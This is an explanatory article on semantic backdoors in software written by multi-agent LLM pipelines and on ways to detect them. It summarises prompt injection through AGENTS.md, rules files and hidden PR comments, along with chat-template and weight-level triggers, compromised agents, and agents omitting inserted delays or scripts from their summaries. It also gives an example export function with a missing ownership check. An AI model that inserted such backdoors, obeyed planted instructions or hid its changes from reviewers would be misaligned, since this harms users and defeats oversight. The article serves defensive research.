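# Semantic backdoors in code written by teams of AI agents, and how they are detected

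## What a semantic backdoor is and how teams of coding agents work

A semantic backdoor is hidden behaviour that a program shows only under a condition an attacker chose in advance. Otherwise, the program passes its tests and does what its users asked for. When the condition is met, the program departs from its specification, the written statement of what the software may and may not do, and carries out the harmful behaviour, called the payload. A search for broken syntax or suspicious words is unlikely to find it, because the code is valid and the harm comes from the combined effect of ordinary instructions.

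Software backdoors are much older than code-writing AI. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) defines a code-level backdoor as hidden functionality in source code that gives extra privileges to anyone who knows the secret input. In one of the paper's cases, attackers tampered with the official release of the file server vsFTPd so that the username ":)" opened a remote shell with full control of the machine. In 2024 attackers placed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that the remote-login program OpenSSH depends on. Performance anomalies led to its discovery.

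Some systems divide software development among several language model agents. One designs the software, and others write, review and test it. This sequence of agents is called a pipeline. A pipeline can produce a semantic backdoor even when each agent's contribution looks sensible, which makes it harder to decide where a detector should look.

### Vulnerabilities, malware and prompt injection

An accidental vulnerability can do the same damage as a backdoor. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course Around the OWASP Application Security Verification* (2021) includes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that "could be exploited by a threat source", along with a similar definition from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. Neither definition mentions intent, so a backdoor is a vulnerability under both. It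 differs from an accidental vulnerability because somebody wanted it there and knows the condition that opens it.

The term is also used more loosely. *ROSA* (2025), which presents a tool for finding backdoors in existing programs, includes "unintentional" backdoors, such as debug access that a developer forgot to remove. Attackers can also deliberately make a backdoor look like a mistake. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report on open-source security, uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised as an exploitable bug, and notes that a good one can be indistinguishable from a normal programming mistake. Investigators then need evidence from outside the code, such as a hijacked developer account. In the report's random sample of 521 security advisories, 17% related to explicitly malicious behaviour, so most of the weaknesses a search finds are likely to be mistakes.

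Openly malicious software is easier to recognise than a semantic backdoor. In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) inserted a function that reads a system's password file and uploads it to an outside address. They note that spotting it should be trivial. Hardly any program needs such a function, so a reviewer can reject it without knowing what the program is for. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), an experiment with coding agents that modify themselves, one of the resulting agents added a hidden data leak to otherwise correct data-handling code. This is harder to recognise because data handlers normally move data, so a reviewer needs a statement of where the data may go to tell that this transfer is wrong.

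In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes malicious prompts, written in invisible characters, inside the configuration files that guide an agent's code generation. Such an injection is one way to get a backdoor into software. Cleaning the configuration file later does not remove the backdoor from programs the agent has already written. A backdoor can also come from the model's own weights, without any injected text. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a model to write vulnerable code when its prompt describes a multi-agent setting.

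### Two meanings of "semantic"

The literature has no settled definition of a semantic backdoor. Most papers use the term for a backdoor in a compromised model, and "semantic" describes what triggers it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks triggered by specific tokens from attacks triggered by the meaning of the input. A model with a meaning-based trigger might describe a certain politician negatively in every answer about that person, however the user phrases the question.

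*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) instead stresses that an input can have a semantic feature, such as a car of a rare colour in a photograph, without the attacker tampering with the input at the time of use. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), a study of image classifiers, mentions that the term is also used for speech sounds, for networks that process graphs and for communication systems.

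The boundary between semantic triggers and fixed strings of tokens is less clear for models that write code. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which deals with the hardware description language Verilog, sorts triggers into words, sentences and semantic triggers. Its example of a semantic trigger is the single word "security" added to the request for a module. The word counts as semantic because it looks natural there, which is a much weaker requirement than dependence on meaning. *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (Wu and Sang, 2024) claims to be the first to use "ambiguous semantic triggers" against code models. The model is supposed to react to signs that the user cannot program, but by default the experiments used one fixed sentence saying so. Under the distinction drawn by Das and colleagues, such a trigger would be hard to tell from a string of tokens.

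The word can also describe the program. In this sense, the harm lies in the logic of the code, whether a person, a sound model or a compromised model wrote it. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* also gives an example of this kind, a hardware trojan that leaves the module's logic intact and passes every assertion in its test bench.

A semantic backdoor is in the program, whereas a semantic trigger is a condition that makes a backdoored model misbehave, based on meaning or situation rather than a fixed word. A model with a semantic trigger may well write a semantic backdoor, but either can exist without the other. The models that Das and colleagues study have semantic triggers but produce slanted opinions, not code, and a model with no backdoor can write a semantic backdoor if it faithfully implements a bad design.

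### How a team of agents builds software

An agent is a language model that can take actions. According to Bowers and colleagues, it usually has a profile that states its role, some form of memory, tools such as a code runner, and the ability to plan. Several agents working on one problem form a multi-agent system. Three frameworks from 2023 are the standard examples in this field. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked all three and got each to produce software with hidden malicious functions.

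Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced ChatDev, a system that divides the work into design, coding and testing, always in that order. Coding consists of writing the program and then completing it. Testing consists of code review, where an agent reads the program, and system testing, where the program runs. Two agents handle each subtask. An instructor gives directions and an assistant proposes solutions, and they talk until they agree. The next phase receives the agreed solution without the conversation that led to it. Qian and colleagues chose this because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text, and because too much information distracts the agents. However, it also makes the work harder to check. If the assistant in the design phase gave an odd reason for leaving something out, the agents in the coding phase see the omission but not the reason.

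*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) organizes its agents to follow the routine of a software company. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, an architect uses it to design the system, listing files and interfaces, a project manager hands out tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes the tests. The agents exchange structured documents and diagrams through a shared message pool, and each subscribes to the messages that concern its role. For example, the architect relies mostly on the requirements document and little on messages from the quality-assurance engineer.

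The engineer agent checks its files against the requirements document and the design only when the code fails to run properly. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which used the original 2023 release of MetaGPT as a baseline, reports a related weakness. It found that each role works on the previous role's output instead of the shared task environment, and that files end up where the architect's design put them, even when the task expects them elsewhere.

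*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that assembles a team of agents for each task. A recruiter agent reads the goal and writes descriptions of the experts the task seems to need. These experts then discuss what to do. In a horizontal discussion, every agent contributes a decision and the system merges them. In a vertical discussion, which Chen and colleagues prefer for software, one agent proposes a solution and the others review it until they agree or run out of rounds. The agents carry out the decision, and an evaluator (human or agent) compares the result with the goal. The evaluator's feedback can change the composition of the team in the next round. Discussion can spread errors as well as correct them. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, roughly 10% of the group's errors on a set of mathematics problems arose when an agent with a correct answer gave it up after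 wrong feedback from another agent. Chen and colleagues did not see this with GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues sort the roles in all three frameworks into design, coding and testing. They also point out that ChatDev and AgentVerse broadcast the user's request to the whole team, whereas MetaGPT sends it only to the first agent. This difference matters for detection because later agents in MetaGPT work from a paraphrase. If the paraphrase leaves out a sentence, a later agent can carefully check its work against an incomplete version of the request and miss the problem.

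### The invoice export

A small invented case makes this concrete. A company wants a feature that exports invoices, and under the specification users may export only their own. The finished program offers three formats, CSV (a plain table), PDF and XML (a structured format that other programs can read):

```python
def export_csv(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    require_owner(user, invoice)
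    return to_csv(invoice)

def export_pdf(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    require_owner(user, invoice)
    return to_pdf(invoice)

def export_xml(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    return to_xml(invoice)
```

The flaw in the XML function is a missing ownership check. Each line it does contain also appears in the other two functions, with at most the name of the format changed. It has no strange address, encoded text or dangerous command.

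A user can request an invoice in three formats, and the invoice can be their own or another customer's, which makes six cases. The tests cover the four CSV and PDF cases, and the program handles all of them correctly. It also correctly exports a user's own invoice as XML. It fails only when a user requests another customer's invoice as XML, because it provides the invoice when it should refuse. This is the condition an attacker would know about, and the disclosed invoice is the payload.

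The gap is easy to spot when the three functions are printed side by side, but in a real project they might be in different files. Even then, the missing line would prove little on its own, because many programs check permissions at a central point before any export function runs. Whether the code is faulty also depends on the specification. If the company had asked for an XML export that lets its accountants collect every customer's invoices, and only accountants could reach it, the same three lines would be correct. A tired programmer could also have written identical code by mistake, so the code alone doesn't show whether the omission was deliberate.

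Now suppose a pipeline writes it. The designer lists three export modules. It describes CSV and PDF as downloads for customers "with ownership check", and XML as a format for accounting software, which is a fair description of what people use XML for. The coder follows the design and adds the check only to the CSV and PDF modules. The reviewer approves the code because it matches the design. The tester writes tests only for the two formats that customers will download, and the tests pass.

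Each step has a reasonable justification, and the same code could have been produced in three ways. All four agents may have made an honest mistake. An attacker may control the designer and have relied on the other three agents to do their jobs. Or the attacker may control several agents and have split the payload among them so that no single piece is harmful on its own, which is called a distributed backdoor.

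### What a detector can see

A detector for semantic backdoors can draw on several layers of evidence. They differ in what they would contain in the invoice case.

| Layer | What belongs to it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Code text | Source files and the changes to them | An XML function without the ownership check |
| Program behaviour | What the program returns or refuses when it runs | Another customer's invoice, in one case out of six |
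| Agent messages | Designs, instructions, reviews, test reports | A design that mentions the check for two formats out of three |
| System events | Files opened, processes started, network connections | Ordinary file writes and test runs |
| The model itself | Its internal activity, and how its output changes with its input | A fault only if one of the agents runs on a backdoored model |

A detector's view is the part of this evidence that it receives. Static analysis checks code against rules without running it, and its view is only the code text. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, and its view may be only the system events. A detector could also receive the whole run, which is the full record of the agents' messages, tool calls and file changes on one task.

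Local benignness means that every piece of a backdoor looks harmless in the detector's view, while the assembled whole is harmful. It depends on both the backdoor and the view. The XML function is locally benign for a detector that reads one function at a time, but a detector that reads it together with the two other functions and the specification can see the contradiction.

### How researchers measure detection

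Suppose a test set contains 10 backdoored programs and 100 harmless ones, and a detector flags 8 of the backdoored programs and 5 of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate, the share of backdoored programs it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless programs it flags, is 5%. Either rate is nearly useless on its own, because a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%.

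Wang and Mannby encountered almost the same problem. They asked an AI auditor whether a hidden policy was present in a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test detection methods on it. The auditor flagged the faulty model in 10 out of 10 runs, but it also flagged the clean model in 9 out of 10, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling the two apart.

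Kokkonis and colleagues report more useful figures for Lily, their tool for vetting changes to open-source projects. On individual changes, Lily detected 90% of backdoors on average and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes. On complete releases, which bundle many changes, it detected 83% of backdoors and raised false alarms on 4.3% of safe releases. The test sets are small. With 432 safe changes, 0.2% is about one false alarm per pass through the set, and with 50 safe releases, 4.3% is about two. The 90% detection rate is based on only 13 backdoored changes, each of which Lily examined 20 times.

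Many detectors return a score, and the user decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless cases without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counted as half. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is the pair with the attack at 0.4 and the harmless case at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

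Even with a good AUROC, a team must choose an alarm threshold, which trades missed attacks against false alarms. At a threshold of 0.65, this detector catches two of three attacks and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third attack but also flags one in three harmless cases. Two teams could therefore report the same AUROC but see different rates of missed attacks and false alarms.

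Attack success rate, which measures the attack rather than the detector, is the share of attempts in which the harmful behaviour ends up in the software or is executed. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, the experimenters set up hidden tests that a program could pass only if it contained the backdoor, and the most successful agent then put the hidden leak into 12 of 30 programs (40%).

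Researchers measure attack success differently, and the choice of measure can change the reported rate substantially. Wu and Sang count an attack as successful when the model's answer to a request with the trigger contains the malicious code. They also report a "survival rate", which is the share of programs doing their proper job that also contain working malicious code. Suppose a model answers 20 such requests with 20 programs, of which 12 contain the malicious code. Ten of the 20 pass their tests, and 8 of those 10 contain malicious code that works. The attack success rate is then 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the survival rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Counting only working programs with working malicious code, out of all 20 attempts, would give 40%. Wang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each program could carry out the malicious action, and its verdicts agreed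 with those of human evaluators 86% of the time on average.

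## How a backdoor gets into code written by several agents

An attacker can get a backdoor into a pipeline's software without writing any code, by influencing the agents that write it. That influence can come through the user's request, a compromised agent, the project's files and dependencies, or the packaging and training of the model that the agents run on. An attacker can also divide the payload among several agents. Each route leaves traces in different layers of evidence, so a detector that works against one route can miss backdoors introduced through another.

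### The user's request

*Shadows in the Code* is the most detailed study of malicious requests and compromised agents. Wang and colleagues took 40 ordinary software requirements from a collection published with ChatDev, one from each category in the collection. They combined each requirement with each of 12 malicious behaviours, giving 480 test cases. The behaviours come from five families of malware: trojans, spyware, adware, ransomware and viruses. One behaviour secretly sends everything the user types to an attacker. Another encrypts the user's files and tells the user to contact the attacker for the password.

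These behaviours do not depend on a secret condition. Spyware that records keystrokes does so whenever the program runs, so a tester could catch it by watching the program's network connections during an ordinary run. The same tester would see nothing wrong with the invoice export until somebody requested another customer's invoice as XML. The study is therefore good evidence that agents will write hidden harmful functions, but weaker evidence about semantic backdoors in the strict sense.

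In the malicious-user scenario, all the agents are benign. The attacker is the person who orders the software, and the victims are the people who later use it. The request contains an ordinary requirement followed by the malicious task. This attack succeeded in 93% of cases on ChatDev, 45% on MetaGPT and 71% on AgentVerse. Wang and colleagues think MetaGPT resisted the attack best because only its first agent receives the request, so the malicious task can be lost in paraphrasing before it reaches the engineer agent.

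The clearest evidence of this attack is in the agents' messages, because the request itself describes the harm. On ChatDev and AgentVerse, a detector could find that description in the messages to any agent, but on MetaGPT it would have to read what the first agent received. The malicious function also appears in the code. Examining the model would reveal nothing, because the model is sound and is following bad instructions. A filter that searches requests for suspicious program code would miss many attacks, since more than 54% of attempts still succeeded when the attack text contained only a short summary of the hidden task.

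The software made under attack was about as complete, executable and consistent with the request as normal software, so poor quality is not a reliable warning sign either. However, the study measured consistency by the similarity between the code and the ordinary requirement, and a program can score well on that even if it contains a lot of code that nobody asked for.

Wang and colleagues repeated the malicious-user attack on ChatDev with 13 different models, all from 2025 or earlier. Success ranged from 42% with Llama-3.1-8B to 93% with GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that more advanced models are usually more vulnerable. The three Llama models fit this pattern, with success rates of 42%, 69% and 78% in order of increasing size, but GPT-4o-mini, a small model, does not. The smallest Llama model refused or produced harmless software in only about 10% of cases, so caution does not explain its low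 rate. In nearly half of all cases, the attack failed for some other reason, most likely because the model tried to write the malicious function and could not make it work.

### A compromised agent

In the other scenario, the user is honest and the malicious task is in the profiles of one or more agents. This could happen to a company that builds its pipeline from specialist agents made by other firms. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases on ChatDev, 84% on MetaGPT and 45% on AgentVerse. These rates are for the most damaging of seven combinations of compromised phases, so an attacker who controlled an agent in another phase would usually succeed less often.

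The order of the frameworks has changed, and AgentVerse is now the most resistant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its group discussions, which prevent a malicious agent from controlling a whole phase of the work on its own. A malicious agent can do so in MetaGPT, where the study counts only the engineer as part of the coding phase and the engineer's decisions go straight into the program.

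The position of the compromised agent made a large difference:

- On ChatDev, compromising only the testing phase worked best, and compromising only the design phase hardly ever worked. ChatDev's testing phase includes a programmer who can still change the code, which helps to explain why it is so exposed.
- On MetaGPT, the coding phase was the most dangerous single phase and the design phase the least.
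- On AgentVerse, the coding phase was again the most dangerous, while design and testing were about equal.

Compromising more agents did not always help the attacker. On ChatDev, attacking coding and testing together succeeded less often than attacking testing alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the testing agents remember the output of earlier phases, and that the accumulated harmful material triggers the model's safety training. Compromising every agent was not the most effective attack on any of the three frameworks. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the ordinary task and the secret one, which makes the agents hesitate.

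Based on these results, Wang and colleagues recommend strict security checks in the later phases. That is sensible for the malware they tested, which somebody eventually has to write into the program, but the results do not show that the design phase is safe. In the invoice case, the designer introduces the flaw by leaving something out, so the honest agents who follow have no harmful instruction to refuse. The study did not test omissions of this kind.

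A compromised agent is harder to find in the messages than a malicious request, because the user's request is clean and the agent does not have to mention its secret task to the other agents. The evidence is in the agent's profile and the code it produces, so a detector that checks the conversation without the profiles can miss the cause. Bowers and colleagues examined whether other agents notice the code, using three different combinations of agents.

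### Defensive instructions

Wang and colleagues also tested a defence in which they instructed the agents not to access sensitive data without authorization, copy the program into other files or insert harmful code. They put these instructions in the agents' profiles when the user was malicious, and in the user's request when the agents were compromised, because the attacker already controlled the profiles in that case.

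The defence lowered the success of malicious users by 73 percentage points on ChatDev, 40 on MetaGPT and 49 on AgentVerse. Against compromised agents, the reductions were 45, 7 and 42 points. Subtracting them from the original rates gives the following picture:

| Framework | Malicious user, undefended | Malicious user, defended | Compromised agents, undefended | Compromised agents, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
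| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

MetaGPT's 77% stands out, and the framework's routing is a likely explanation. The routing keeps a malicious request away from the engineer, so it may also keep a warning in the user's request from reaching a compromised engineer. Wang and colleagues say only that defending from the user's side is harder.

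Protecting only the most important agents worked nearly as well against malicious users as protecting all of them. These were the design agents on MetaGPT, the testing agents on ChatDev and the coding agents on AgentVerse. The MetaGPT result makes sense because the request enters through the design phase. The study did not measure how often the defensive text would make agents refuse harmless work, which a company would need to know before using it.

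The figures are also limited because, apart from the comparison of 13 models, they all come from GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o judge agreed with human evaluators 86.34% of the time on average, ranging from 76% for programs that redirect users to advertising sites to 97% for programs that force advertisements onto the screen. The evaluators checked 407 programs, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo in ChatDev with a malicious user, so nobody checked the judge's verdicts on MetaGPT, AgentVerse or compromised agents. Errors at this rate are unlikely to explain the gap between 93% and 45%, but they make small differences between frameworks or phases uncertain.

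### Project files and dependencies

Coding agents read much more than the user's request. Many projects contain an AGENTS.md file, which tells agents about the project's conventions, and agents treat it as trustworthy. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack through this file. The company's security testers created a small project that used a malicious library, and a developer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the greeting the program prints. During the task, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex followed the instructions in that file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program.

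The pull-request summary, which describes a proposed change to the people who must approve it, did not mention the delay. The planted file contained an instruction for Codex to leave it out, and a comment in the code gave the same instruction to any AI summarizer. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have approved the change without knowing about the delay. The code still contained the delay and the comment, and the system events showed a library writing an instruction file during the build, which is unusual. Anyone who started the program would have noticed the delay because it was unconditional, but a semantic backdoor introduced in the same way would not be so easy to notice.

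NVIDIA acknowledges that the attacker needs a malicious library in the project and can therefore already run code there. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. The objection is fair about access, but the attack puts the payload in the project's own source code, where it stays after the library is gone.

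SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports that researchers at the security company Pillar Security demonstrated a similar attack in 2025. They used invisible characters to hide instructions in a file of coding rules. GitHub Copilot and Cursor both then added an external script to a web page without mentioning it in their replies. Both vendors answered that users are responsible for checking what the tools produce. A person reading the rules file would have seen nothing odd, but scanning it for invisible characters or checking the finished page would have revealed the attack.

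Hidden text can also reach the agent that reviews code. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Manifold Security put a comment in the description of a pull request. The web page did not display the comment, but the reviewer's agent received it. The agent then read a confidential page in another project and posted its contents where the attacker could see them. The attack leaked data and did not add a backdoor to the code, but it matters here because a pipeline may depend on its reviewer to catch backdoors. It required an agent that could use its tools without asking for permission. The agent was allowed to take every action it took, so each system event would have looked legitimate on its own. Only the sequence of events was suspicious when compared with the request for a review.

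### The model's packaging

Developers who run an open model on their own machines usually download it as a package. The package includes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the format the model expects. The template runs every time somebody uses the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the template without changing the weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a hidden instruction to the model's input.

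A backdoor tested on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, was triggered by the phrase "make it production ready". In five trials without the phrase, the agent built a web application and the files contained nothing unusual. In five trials where the developer included the phrase in the request, the agent did the legitimate work but also added a script from the attacker's server to the page. Its explanation covered only the legitimate work. When someone opened the finished application, the script sent login credentials to the attacker.

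There were only five trials of each kind, but tests on other tasks support the general method. Across 18 models, the altered templates lowered accuracy on factual questions from about 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and made almost no difference when it was absent. The OpenHands case shows that the route works for a coding agent, but not how a separate reviewer or tester would respond. Fogel and colleagues present it as an attack on a multi-agent system, but they describe one main agent that edits files, runs commands and browses the web. They also call the phrase a semantic trigger, but by the distinction used so far it is a fixed string, because the template checks for those exact words.

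Evidence of the backdoor appears in the template, in the complete text that the model receives after the template runs, and in the web page, but not in the model's weights or in a log of what the user typed. The altered packages passed all the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. A developer could still catch the change by comparing the template with the one the model's original maker published.

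### The model's training

An attacker can also train the harmful behaviour into a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware in a model's files, for which conventional scanners are the first line of defence. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, comes closest to demonstrating a model that writes semantic backdoors. AISLE's specially trained models repaired vulnerabilities correctly in ordinary projects. When they made the same kind of repair in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added a line that writes "Hacked" to the system's log.

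This trigger is semantic because the models recognized the kernel from its file paths and coding style. A search for a secret word would find nothing. The added line is visible in the code, but it was only a harmless marker, and a real attacker would choose something less conspicuous. Wang and Mannby's model also responds to a situation, writing vulnerable code when its prompt describes a multi-agent setting.

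Other attacks do harm while the agent is working, not through the software it writes. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to issue a harmful command when a trigger, a fixed keyword, appeared in the material they read during a task. The program that connects the model to its tools then executed the command. Depending on the version, the command deleted the project's files, leaked the commands that the user typed later, or opened the machine to the attacker. The highest success rate was 96.2%, and nearly all versions issued no harmful command when the keyword was absent.

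Because the payload is a tool call, a reviewer could approve every line of the finished code and still miss the attack. The evidence is in the tool calls, the system events and the model's reasoning, which is the text in which it works out what to do next. The backdoored models acknowledged the trigger in their reasoning before they acted. When Syros and colleagues trained versions without this acknowledgement, the attack succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on unfamiliar projects. Monitoring the reasoning would therefore have worked well in this experiment, but the researchers expect that other training methods could hide the signs.

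Ordinary performance tests would not have exposed these models. After further training, the smaller one scored 35.6% on a set of terminal tasks, against 31.0% for the clean model, and 40.9% on a set of real software repairs, against 42.9%. In a separate experiment, the backdoor worked only when the model had access to a particular tool of the coding program Claude Code. Without that tool, the success rate was zero even when the keyword was present, so a test in an environment that lacked it would have missed the backdoor. The researchers ran all the experiments in sandboxes, where the commands could do no outside damage, and did not release the models. Some of them also wrote about the threat on Microsoft's security blog in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and models can let attackers run code on a victim's machine.

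An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor in a model without retraining it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique Microsoft's researchers used to change fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a model. The changed model behaved normally in evaluations but ran an attacker's command when it met the trigger, which could be as ordinary as a change of date. AI agents that inspected the weights could identify the changes, but they needed the original weights for comparison to do so reliably. Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such inspections.

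Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for signs of poisoning inside a model, such as memorized training examples and unusual patterns of attention around a trigger. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A company that uses a proprietary model over the internet doesn't have those files, so it can't run the scanner. The scanner is also less suited to a backdoor that adds a differently worded flaw to each program.

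### A payload divided among several agents

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each compromised agent has the whole malicious task in its profile, so an investigator who finds one such profile knows what the attack is. A distributed backdoor does not have this weakness, because its pieces form a working attack only when the agents pass their results along in a particular order. Researchers have demonstrated this in a sandbox by placing the pieces in the agents' tools, and the agents still performed normally on ordinary tasks.

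The demonstration focused on harmful actions such as stealing data, but the idea also applies to code. An attacker who controlled the designer, the coder and the tester in the invoice case would not have to mention stolen invoices in the instructions to any of them. The evidence would lie in how their decisions fit together, so a detector needs the specification and the order of events as well as the individual messages and files.

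### Cases in real use

The attacks described so far are all demonstrations by researchers or security companies. Some used real products, such as Codex, Copilot and OpenHands, but the testers planted the malicious material themselves. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus. None of the studies and news reports cited here documents a semantic backdoor that a team of agents wrote into software in real use.

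However, attackers have targeted the tools and files that such teams depend on. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on the public index that programmers install Python packages from. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the package had more than 190,000 downloads a month. The framework worked as usual while a hidden program collected passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside address. This was ordinary malware that no agent had written. The evidence was in the package's files and network connections, so checking the agents' messages would not have revealed the attack.

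*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, a reposted forensic analysis, reports that in June 2026 an attacker used a contributor's account to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories. The files ran the attacker's code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or a conventional code editor. The attacker used the same kind of project file that NVIDIA and Pillar Security had used in their tests, but to run malware directly rather than to make an agent write a backdoor.

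The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Investigators can recognize a stolen password or a strange network address as a sign of an attack, but they would probably record a deliberately omitted ownership check as an ordinary mistake and correct it.

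## The view that the code itself is the place to look

The best reason to look for backdoors in the code is that the code is what will run. Design documents, messages between agents and descriptions of changes can be wrong or deliberately misleading, but they affect users only through the program. If the XML export in the invoice example exposes other customers' invoices, the cause is in its source code, and anyone who has that code can inspect it.

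A company can also check code without knowing where it came from. A backdoor may start with a malicious request, a compromised agent, a planted project file or a poisoned model. The company may have no record of these, but it does have the finished program. In NVIDIA's test, Codex left the planted delay out of its summary, but the delay was still in the source file. The argument does not cover attacks like the one in *Kerkoporta*, where the agent does the damage by running commands while it works and may leave the finished program clean.

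Static rules also take little compute, so a scanner can check every change. It gives the same result whenever it receives the same code, and a team can trace an alarm back to the rule that raised it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that attackers can put natural-language instructions in code to manipulate an AI reviewer. Such instructions have no effect on a scanner that only matches patterns.

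However, every method needs something to compare the code with. Static rules use known bad patterns, outlier detectors use ordinary code, tests use expected results, and reviewers use whatever documents they have. Whether a method finds the invoice fault depends on what it compares the code with.

### Static rules and data flow

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the static analysis rules for 247 vulnerabilities into three kinds. String matching looks for particular text, such as the name of an outdated encryption function. Constant analysis looks at fixed values, such as a setting that stops the program from checking a website's security certificate. Data-flow analysis follows a value from where it enters the program to where it could do harm. For example, it raises an alarm if a user types a file name and the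 program opens that file without first checking that the name is safe.

The invoice program contains no outdated function and no dangerous setting. Its data flow also looks ordinary. The user supplies an invoice number, and the program loads that invoice and returns it, as every legitimate export does. A general-purpose rule therefore has nothing to flag.

The company could write its own scanner rule that forbids an export function from returning an invoice unless `require_owner` has run first. This rule would flag the XML function every time. But somebody would first have to work out from the specification what the fault would look like, and the rule would raise false alarms in a project that checks ownership centrally, or on an export meant for accountants.

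Yan and colleagues also tested scanners against an attacker who tries to evade them. In their attack, CodeBreaker, a language model rewrites vulnerable code until three scanners (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code) no longer flag it, while the vulnerability remains. They then ran the rewritten code through two scanners that had not been used in the rewriting. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the versions of each vulnerability it had a rule for. CodeQL did better on some vulnerabilities, catching 38% of the versions of one and 18% of another, but it caught no versions of eight of the 15 vulnerabilities tested.

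More recent results are similarly uneven. *Poison with Style* (2026) ran CodeShield, Meta's code scanner, on vulnerable code from a poisoned model. The scanner found 75% of the cases in which user input could reach the operating system as a command, but no cases of three other weaknesses.

Both studies are also easier tests than the invoice case in one respect, because their programs contain recognised types of vulnerability. The attacker's secret trigger is in the model that writes the code, so a scanner with the right rule can find the vulnerability without knowing the trigger. In the invoice case, however, the missing ownership check breaks a rule specific to one company.

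### Outliers in tokens and program structure

Outlier detection needs no list of bad patterns, because it looks for whatever is unusual. ONION, a defence designed to find triggers in text, does this one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). As *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) describes it, ONION flags tokens whose removal makes the text much less surprising to a language model. The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

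perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a request has a perplexity of 80 and deleting one odd word lowers it to 30. That word then has a suspicion score of 50, whereas deleting an ordinary word would change the perplexity very little.

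This method is useless for the invoice export. All the tokens in the XML function are common, and the fault is a missing line, which cannot be found by deleting the tokens that are present.

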